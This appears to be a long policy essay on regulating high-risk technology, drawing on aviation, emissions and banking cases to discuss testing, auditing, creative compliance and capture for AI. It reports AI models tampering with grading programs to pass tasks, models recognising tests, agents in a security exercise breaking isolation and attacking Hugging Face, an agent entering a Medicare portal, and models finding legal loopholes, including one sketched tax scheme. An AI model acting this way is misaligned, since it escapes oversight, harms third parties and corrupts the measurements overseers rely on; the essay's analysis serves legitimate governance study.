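An auditor compares a firm's claims with its records and questions its staff. This can expose a false statement, but the auditor has to get most of the records from the firm. The audit may also miss a badly designed test if the firm describes the test accurately.

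Testing gives the most direct evidence because the tester watches what the system does. It is especially important for software, since there is no general way to tell from a program's text whether it will do harm. But tests can support only limited claims about rare failures. Two pairs of researchers calculated those limits in 1993.

### How much a test can prove

Suppose that a tester runs a system n times and it never fails. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

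(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication still cannot rule out a true rate of 3%. The figure of almost 17 million flights for a new type of airliner comes from the same rule.

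Engineers often require a critical aircraft system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But to demonstrate with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, a tester would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines running side by side.

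NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times as strict in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a tester would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one machine, and 114 years with 10,000 machines. They add that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

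Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it lasts another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. Good evidence from other sources can improve these odds. But someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then claims that it will typically run for a million without failing must essentially have believed this before the test began.

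Repairing the faults found in testing brings diminishing gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so the tester then has to start counting again.

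### Assumptions that AI strains

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system does not change, and that the tester can recognise a failure. Aircraft flight-control software comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions, because the readings of speed, height and angle it receives vary within known limits, and engineers can freeze the program once they have tested it.

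Users can type anything into a general-purpose AI model, and some deliberately search for requests that get past its safeguards. A tester who samples requests at random could easily miss one that an attacker finds in an afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, a problem Littlewood and Strigini did not have to consider.

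Developers also adjust their models between releases, and each adjustment weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Even an unchanged model can behave differently during a long task, because an agent's next step depends on what it has read and done so far. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure varies over time, a tester has to measure it separately at each point of interest. This takes far more testing than their original totals, which were already impossible to reach.

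Rare failures are easier to test for in AI than in many other systems, because a developer can run millions of test conversations. Three million without a particular failure would put its rate below one in a million. But if people held a billion conversations a day with the model, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day. That might be acceptable if the failure were a wrong train time, but far from acceptable if it were help with a weapon.

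Easier testing also shifts doubt to the tests themselves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main question is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program marks the results correctly. For AI, marking is often a matter of judgement. Models often disagree about whether an answer complies with a rule, as He and colleagues found, so the measured failure rate can depend on which model does the marking.

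Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that a single numerical limit applies to what can be shown about every system. A short program that shuts down a reactor allows much stronger claims than a large air traffic control system. By the same reasoning, a regulator can learn a good deal from testing an AI system that does one narrow job, and much less from testing a general-purpose model.

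### How engineers certify what they cannot test

Airliners are very safe even though nobody tested their software for 340,000 years. Engineers also rely on evidence other than testing. They prefer simple designs, change trusted designs in small steps, and build physical parts to withstand more stress than they will meet. This extra margin helps less with software, which tends to fail on a particular combination of inputs rather than under measurable strain.

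A regulator can learn only a little from a development method's good record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its projects and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, that chance is 90%, which is too low to justify approving an airliner. In 2011 they complained that engineers still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked.

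Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Software-related accidents happened because the requirements were wrong, when engineers overlooked a hazard or misjudged how the system would interact with pilots, sensors or weather. Slow and expensive reviews have evidently been good at showing that software meets its requirements, but they offer much less protection when the requirements are wrong.

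Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe themselves as outsiders to AI, have worked for decades on assurance, which means showing that a system is safe enough to use. For an ordinary critical system, engineers describe its surroundings, list what could go wrong, write a requirement to deal with each hazard, and check the finished system against the requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot complete the list of hazards because it does not know where customers will use the model. No one understands a trained model well enough to check it as engineers check ordinary software, either. Developers are left with random tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods "deliver very low confidence".

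One proposal is to add a guard, a simple separate program that checks what the model does. Engineers can verify the guard even if they cannot verify the model. Nuclear engineers similarly monitor a reactor through a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following everything in its core. A guard would suit an agent that makes payments, because a short program can compare each amount with a limit. It would help much less with an agent that gives medical advice, because no short program can recognise bad advice.

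### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far better access to the 737 MAX than any regulator has to a frontier AI model. FAA pilots flew the aircraft before the agency approved the design, but the agency still did not understand the software that later caused two crashes.

Like many regulators, the FAA delegates. It authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and they are supposed to put the public's interest ahead of the company's. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* describes official charts in which Boeing's share of this work rose from a third to nearly 90% within three years.

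The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had fitted larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations, and MCAS compensated by automatically moving a surface on the tail to lower the nose. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. The House Transportation Committee reconstructed what people knew at each stage.

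| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly, and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agrees |
| July 2015 | Boeing adds the slow reaction to an internal document, which it will update six times by 2018 without telling the FAA |
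| December 2015 | Another authorised employee asks by email whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS |
| March 30, 2016, 8:00 am | Two senior Boeing managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS act at lower speeds |
| March 30, 2016, 11:16 am | Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who does not know of the redesign agrees |
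| June 2016 | A Boeing engineer asks whether repeated activation is a safety issue, and a colleague thinks not, though he sees that a pilot could end up fighting the software |
| March 2017 | The FAA approves the aircraft |
| October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes after MCAS activates more than 20 times |
| March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes after MCAS activates four times, killing 157 people |

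The simulator result mattered because, according to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Yet Boeing had no legal duty to pass the result on. The staff who made the June 2013 plan wrote that emphasising a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", meaning more scrutiny and more expense. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, criticise Boeing severely, but even they find it difficult to know whether the company meant to deceive pilots or only showed poor judgement.

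The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found in its first review that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard of the redesign, but certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training had not, according to Courthouse News. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. The OIG's second review, quoted in The Columbian, found a more basic weakness. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models, and it did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not list it among them.

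The watchdog also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An aircraft can therefore pass a detailed legal procedure without the officials in charge knowing the most important facts about it. The House Transportation Committee took this as proof that the procedure was defective.

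Delegation can reasonably be defended because no agency can employ an expert on every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. The email of December 2015 supports this, since one of the authorised employees asked the right question. But the question was raised inside the company and did not lead to a demand from the regulator. The watchdog also found that the arrangement did not make these employees independent enough.

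Better information would not have solved everything. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A regulator's own tests can also be compromised. When the FAA re-examined the MAX after the crashes, it used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

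### Measuring AI models in 2026

AI regulators have to work with weaker measurements. One of the best known is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The research organisation METR publishes time horizons, and in June 2026 it gave three incompatible ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider them robust.

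For example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating, such as by tampering with the program that marks its work, and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if those runs are left out. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do the work might choose the lowest figure, while a regulator worried about what the model can achieve by any means might choose the highest. A law that used time horizons as a threshold would have to specify how to score cheating, and even then the result would depend on testers catching it.

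The incidents of 2026 also show that a developer may not know what its own systems have done. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

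OpenAI could not have reported the incident before it knew about it, whatever the law required. A regulator that also took reports from victims could have learned of the attack four days sooner, but not who was behind it. An auditor with access to the agents' messages might have foreseen the attack, but only if they were reading the messages that week.

In another case the delay was much longer. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government in September. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the wait after August but not the two months before it. To shorten the earlier delay, a law would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search those records promptly.

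### Who reads the reports?

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose AI models. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reported that the Commission's AI Office had about 145 staff, a figure from an unnamed Commission official. Roughly 35 of them supervised the most powerful models, according to the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, and the article said the work would probably require more than 150. Recruitment was slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales cannot compete with AI firms' salaries.

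By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each of more than 50 nuclear power plants, or over 100 people in total, in addition to the specialists at its offices. The comparison makes the AI Office look weaker than it is, because only a few companies develop frontier models and its 35 people amount to several for each. But its staff have to keep up with AI models, which change far faster than reactor designs.

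Aviation shows that staff numbers alone are not enough to judge a regulator's capacity for oversight. The FAA employs thousands of people on safety, but the office that supervised Boeing had fewer than 50 people, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under delegated authority. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that engineers in the FAA office struggled to do their own certification work while also supervising Boeing's. The AI Office could have the same problem if its staff spend their time reading what developers send and nobody is left to test the developers' claims.

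A small office also has to choose which dangers to look for. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in the same Swedish article against assigning all the staff to cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. Her concern is fair, since discrimination or bad medical advice may harm more people in an ordinary year. However, developers have less reason to hide harms that users can see, so an agency with 35 specialists might reasonably concentrate on the things only an insider could discover.

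### What auditors could add

Private auditors could do some of the work that governments lack the staff for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on publicly available information and products. When a developer gives outsiders more access, it can strongly influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, how the developer trained it, how the developer uses its computing power and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would also interview staff and examine unreleased models that the developer uses internally.

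Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and acknowledge that the top two are not yet feasible. For now, even a good audit cannot rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about something important.

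An audit of the second kind could still find a great deal. The worrying simulator result at Boeing was in an internal document for more than three years before the first crash, and the doubts about the sensor were in emails. An auditor with the right to read such records and question the engineers would not have needed a rule requiring Boeing to disclose that test. This is an advantage in regulating AI, because legislators do not know in advance which results a developer should have to disclose.

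An accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it and people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. They also recommend reviews after major changes and automated monitoring between audits.

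If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a separate body to audit the auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for audits, although their proposals would also place stricter controls on those organisations.

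Auditors can find out whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported the bad results and kept its safeguards switched on. Even auditors with access to the model's parameters have to run more tests to find out how it behaves in a situation nobody has tried, and the rule of three applies to those tests as well.

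## How do regulated firms weaken the rules that bind them?

A firm can obey every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose, even when the regulator knows exactly what the firm is doing. Firms can also change the rules by influencing the people who write and enforce them. A legislature can amend a law to close a loophole, but that does not help much if the firms that used the loophole also shape the amendment.

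### Creative compliance

The sociologist Doreen McBarnet and the lawyer Christopher Whelan used the term "creative compliance" for meeting the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They studied, among other cases, British companies that wanted to hide debt in the 1980s. A group of companies had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. The law counted a company as a subsidiary if the group owned more than half of its equity or controlled the composition of its board. So a group could own exactly half of a company's equity and appoint exactly half of its directors, but control it by giving those directors more votes than the others. The company's debts then stayed out of the group's accounts. Parliament widened the definition in 1989 to cover companies over which a group had a "dominant influence".

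Drafters leave some gaps by accident, but in creative compliance paid experts search for the limits of a definition, and a precise definition makes those limits easier to find. McBarnet (2001) argues in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* that better drafting will not be enough unless firms and their advisers also change their attitude to the law.

That attitude can be profitable even when the legal argument is weak. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that American taxpayers who disclose a scheme may avoid penalties if it has a "reasonable basis" in law, even if a court would reject it. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax, the authorities challenge one such scheme in five, and courts reject 60% of those. The taxpayer has to pay the tax in 12% of cases, so the scheme is worth $8.8 million on average, before interest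 and lawyers' fees.

Goodhart's law describes a related problem with measurements. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually paraphrase this as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Training compute, for example, is a rough guide to an AI model's abilities partly because developers have had little reason to keep it low. A law that imposes duties above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives them a reason to stay under it.

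### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly on the basis of a laboratory test, in which the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. Officials had good reason to publish the sequence, since manufacturers need to know what they must achieve and results are comparable only if every car does the same test. But the test is easy to recognise, because the car's speed follows a known pattern and its steering wheel hardly moves.

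From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that checked for signs of an emissions test. During a test, the software ran at full strength the controls on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. On the road it weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Outside researchers, rather than regulators, uncovered the cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesel cars to be cleaner than European ones and paid researchers at West Virginia University to check. In 2013 the researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults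 for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, when American officials were threatening to withhold approval of its next models.

This was fraud rather than creative compliance, because American law expressly banned such "defeat devices". European law banned them too, but made an exception for software needed to protect the engine. Manufacturers used the exception to justify weakening emissions controls in cool weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered Volkswagen software that kept the controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C, and ruled that the exception could not cover software that would weaken them for most of the year.

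The European Union added tests on public roads in 2017, which are much harder for software to recognise. AI regulators also need tests that are hard to recognise, since some models can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to deceive regulators, but a model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so the results may mislead its developer as well as the regulator.

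### How banks measured their own risks

Under the first Basel accord, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so the same amount required $4 million. The weight was the same for every company, so a bank could lend to the riskiest ones, at higher interest, without needing more capital.

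The Basel Committee, the group of banking regulators that writes the accords, tried to fix this by measuring risk more finely. The second accord, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, counts 30 pages in the first accord, 347 in the second and 616 in the third. The number of calculations a large bank needed rose from single figures to several million.

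Letting banks set risk weights with their own models gave them control over the measure that determined their capital requirements. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital. If its model gives the assets an average risk weight of 50%, its capital ratio is 8%. If the model lowers the average to 25%, the ratio doubles to 16%, although the bank is no safer.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual German loans and found that banks systematically under-reported risk, especially the banks with the most to gain from it. An earlier version of the paper estimated that banks' models under-predicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For example, if 2% of a bank's loans defaulted, its model might have predicted only 1% to 1.5%.

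### Simple and complex measures of bank safety

Haldane and Madouros asked whether all this detail had helped to identify weak banks before the financial crisis. They compared the risk-weighted ratio with the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and so weights every asset equally. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. These banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

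Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied a larger group of banks and compared figures from two years. The table shows which ratio helped predict failure in each case.

| Banks studied | Failed or rescued | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 very large banks worldwide | 37 | No | Yes |
| About 8,500 American banks, mostly small | 442 | Yes | No |
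| 589 banks in 16 countries, 2005 figures | 178 | Yes | No |
| The same 589 banks, 2006 figures | 178 | No | Yes |

The last two rows are consistent with Goodhart's law. Risk weights were informative in 2005, when few people expected a crisis, but not a year later, when weak banks had more reason to look strong. Mariathasan and Merrouche found more signs of manipulation in banks with little capital and in those that had adopted the second accord early.

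Haldane and Madouros offer a different explanation, which does not require dishonesty. A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays constant. They argue that simple rules like this also work better for regulators when data are scarce. Banks were estimating thousands or even millions of parameters from at most 20 to 30 years of records, which covered barely one crisis, so the models partly fitted noise. This would also explain the second row, since small banks are simpler to assess.

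Critics doubt that a simple rule would work for long. Lars Frisell, a former official at Sweden's central bank, argues in VoxEU's *Why supervisors should continue measuring financial risks* that a flat ratio is like building sea walls of the same height on every coast. A bank could get around it simply by making riskier loans. Noss and Murphy (2017) argue in *The Dog and the Boomerang* that some financial risks follow more complicated paths, and that complex rules sometimes catch them better.

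Frisell's objection is strong, and Haldane and Madouros partly accept it. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis and may have responded by buying riskier assets, which is another possible reason the ratio predicted so little among them. The ratio may have worked for the largest banks partly because most countries did not yet enforce it. Aikman and colleagues later found again that simple indicators often did better for large banks, but their evidence also predated the third accord, which made the leverage ratio an international target.

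Haldane and Madouros would therefore give the two ratios equal standing. A bank that understated its risks would still have to meet the leverage ratio, while a bank that bought risky assets to exploit the leverage ratio would need more capital under the risk weights. An AI regulator could similarly combine a compute threshold with tests of what a model can do, so a developer would have to get around both.

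### AI systems that search for loopholes

Searching a tax code for loopholes used to require expensive lawyers. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work, using 36 known American tax schemes. They gave each model the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but not the scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

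One of the schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer owns most of an investment fund, which places two opposite bets, so one loses whatever the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share before the fund closes the winning bet. If the share falls from 90% to 10% and each bet moves by $1 million, the taxpayer reports a loss of $900,000 and a gain of $100,000, although the fund broke even.

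The models were much worse at rejecting unworkable schemes. When the researchers broke each known scheme by changing one step, Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 viable. A tax office that used such a model would need experts to sort the real loopholes from the false alarms.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied loopholes that a language model finds without being asked to. They simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before known loopholes were closed, and trained the model by rewarding it for good results under those rules. Its strategies matched 61% of the historical corrections. In the simulation of American drug patents, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then others that bills still before Congress would close.

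However, the same model without the extra training matched 54% when it had as many attempts, so it already had most of this ability. It may have remembered some of the loopholes, since news reports and policy documents had described them. In 20 invented settings, where memory would help less, the model with the extra training found 52% of the planted loopholes and the model without it found 61%. Other AI models simulated the results and did most of the marking, though people agreed with it in 93 of the 100 cases they checked.

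Governments could use such searches to repair a law before they pass it. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) coded a selection of corporate and tax rules and had a program try thousands of ways to organise a multinational company. Every structure they compared did business in the same four countries, so in a well-designed system they should all have paid similar tax. Instead, some kept far more profit, and the most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch law that formed part of a notorious scheme, the "Dutch sandwich". The researchers knew of the scheme when they chose which laws to code, so the result shows only that the method can recover a known loophole.

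Finding a loophole is also easier than closing it. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, many corrections addressed only a strategy's wording, and the model adapted the same scheme to comply with the new wording. New loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds. Tax advisers can run the same searches as governments, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 schemes but shared all of them with researchers at the American tax authority. Drafters have one advantage if they search for loopholes before a law takes effect, because nobody has yet built a business on them and so nobody will lobby to keep them.

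### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of such lobbying in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and brings five firms $40 million each. Households have little reason to fight over $2, but each firm can afford a team of lobbyists. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks if their farmers used many trucks, or if their railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

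A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public, so the benefit alone does not prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should meet a stricter test: say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation.

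The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX meets part of this test. Safety was clearly the public interest, and FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. But the FAA also missed the danger because it lacked information, and a fully independent regulator would have missed it for the same reason. The outcome looks like weak capture at most, since few people would prefer to fly on planes that no authority had examined.

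Regulatory complexity can favour large firms even if nobody lobbies for it. Haldane and Madouros cite an estimate that a mid-sized European bank would need up to 200 full-time staff to comply with the third Basel accord. If a bank 100 times as large needed ten times as many staff, its cost per dollar of assets would be a tenth as high. Behn and colleagues found that large German banks gained from model-based rules at the expense of smaller ones. Large firms can also pay experts to help draft the next version of the rules, and an agency without its own experts may have to rely on theirs.

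### When a company writes its own rules

A firm that can amend the rule itself can weaken it without capturing a regulator. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more capable models, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

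Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It replaced its pledge with published plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

This reasoning may well be correct, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the new policy allows the company to carry on when a model is powerful, its safeguards are inadequate and rivals are close behind, which is when the pledge mattered most. A statute would bind the rivals too, removing much of the reason for abandoning the pledge. California's 2025 law goes only part of the way, because it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

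### The dispute over "moat digging"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Competition law normally forbids rivals from making such agreements, so he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call for a slowdown, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

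Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, responded on September 15 without naming Anthropic. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption from competition law at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks they want barriers against new competitors, which he called "moat digging", though this was his personal opinion and not the result of an investigation. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption, because his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic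 and Google.

Ferguson's suspicion fits Stigler's theory, and the industry has real competition that regulation could reduce. A month earlier, he had described the rivalry between model developers as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But AI companies have also lobbied for weaker rules, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act, while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation.

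Sincere fear and commercial interest can lead a company to support the same rule, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. Carpenter and Moss's test concerns what the rule would do. Compulsory outside testing of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would fall mainly on the companies now asking for regulation and would hardly affect a start-up that trains smaller models. It would therefore do little to protect those companies from start-ups, unless start-ups later needed that much compute to compete. A private agreement among the leading developers about how fast to improve their products is much more suspect, because outsiders could not easily distinguish it from a cartel. A government that wanted such an agreement for safety reasons could reduce the danger by setting the terms itself, publishing them and giving smaller companies a say.

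## Can lawmaking keep up with technical change?

A government that wants to set terms for AI developers has to pass a statute or write a regulation, and either can take years, while developers replace their leading models within months. Legal scholars call this gap between the pace of technology and the pace of law the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that the gap is widening because science and technology have sped up while oversight has become "bogged down and slower".

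American law on email shows how long such a gap can last. In 1986 Congress required the police to get a search warrant for stored messages up to 180 days old, but let them obtain older ones more easily. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their mail, so a message left on a company's computer for six months looked abandoned. People later began to keep years of mail online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant regardless of a message's age. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to change the statute, but the bill died in the Senate. By then lawmakers understood the technology and had a drafted amendment, which suggests that some of what people call the pacing problem is ordinary political deadlock rather than ignorance or slow drafting.

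### Collingridge's dilemma

Passing laws sooner would bring a different problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can cheaply change how it develops, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right change. By the time they know enough, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

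Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Some doctors warned of poisoning almost at once, but good evidence that low levels of lead harm children came decades later, after refineries and car engines had been designed around the additive. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996.

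Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, because people are bad at predicting their effects. By that test, an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers is preferable to one whose parameters anyone can download.

The dilemma is less severe if the law requires firms to prove their products are safe, as it did when Frances Kelsey held up the approval of thalidomide. Regulators can then withhold approval while the risks are unknown. This also delays useful products, and for AI the delay could be long, because developers have no accepted way to show that a general-purpose model is safe.

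### Has American rulemaking slowed?

To issue a regulation, an American agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, and answer the important ones in its final version. Since 1981 presidents have also made most agencies send major regulations to the White House with an analysis of costs and benefits. Courts can strike a regulation down if the agency's reasons are poor. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that these burdens had "ossified" rulemaking, making agencies slow to write regulations and reluctant to revise them.

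Some of the best evidence that rulemaking is slow comes from workplace safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue each standard since 1981, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the car safety agency, after losing in court, wrote fewer new standards and relied more on recalls, which deal with a defect only after cars are on the road.

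Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on much larger collections of federal regulations. In articles published in 2010 and 2012, they reported that agencies still issued many regulations, often fairly quickly, and that the evidence for serious ossification was weak. The Code of Federal Regulations also nearly doubled in size between 1998 and 2019, which shows that agencies had not stopped writing regulations.

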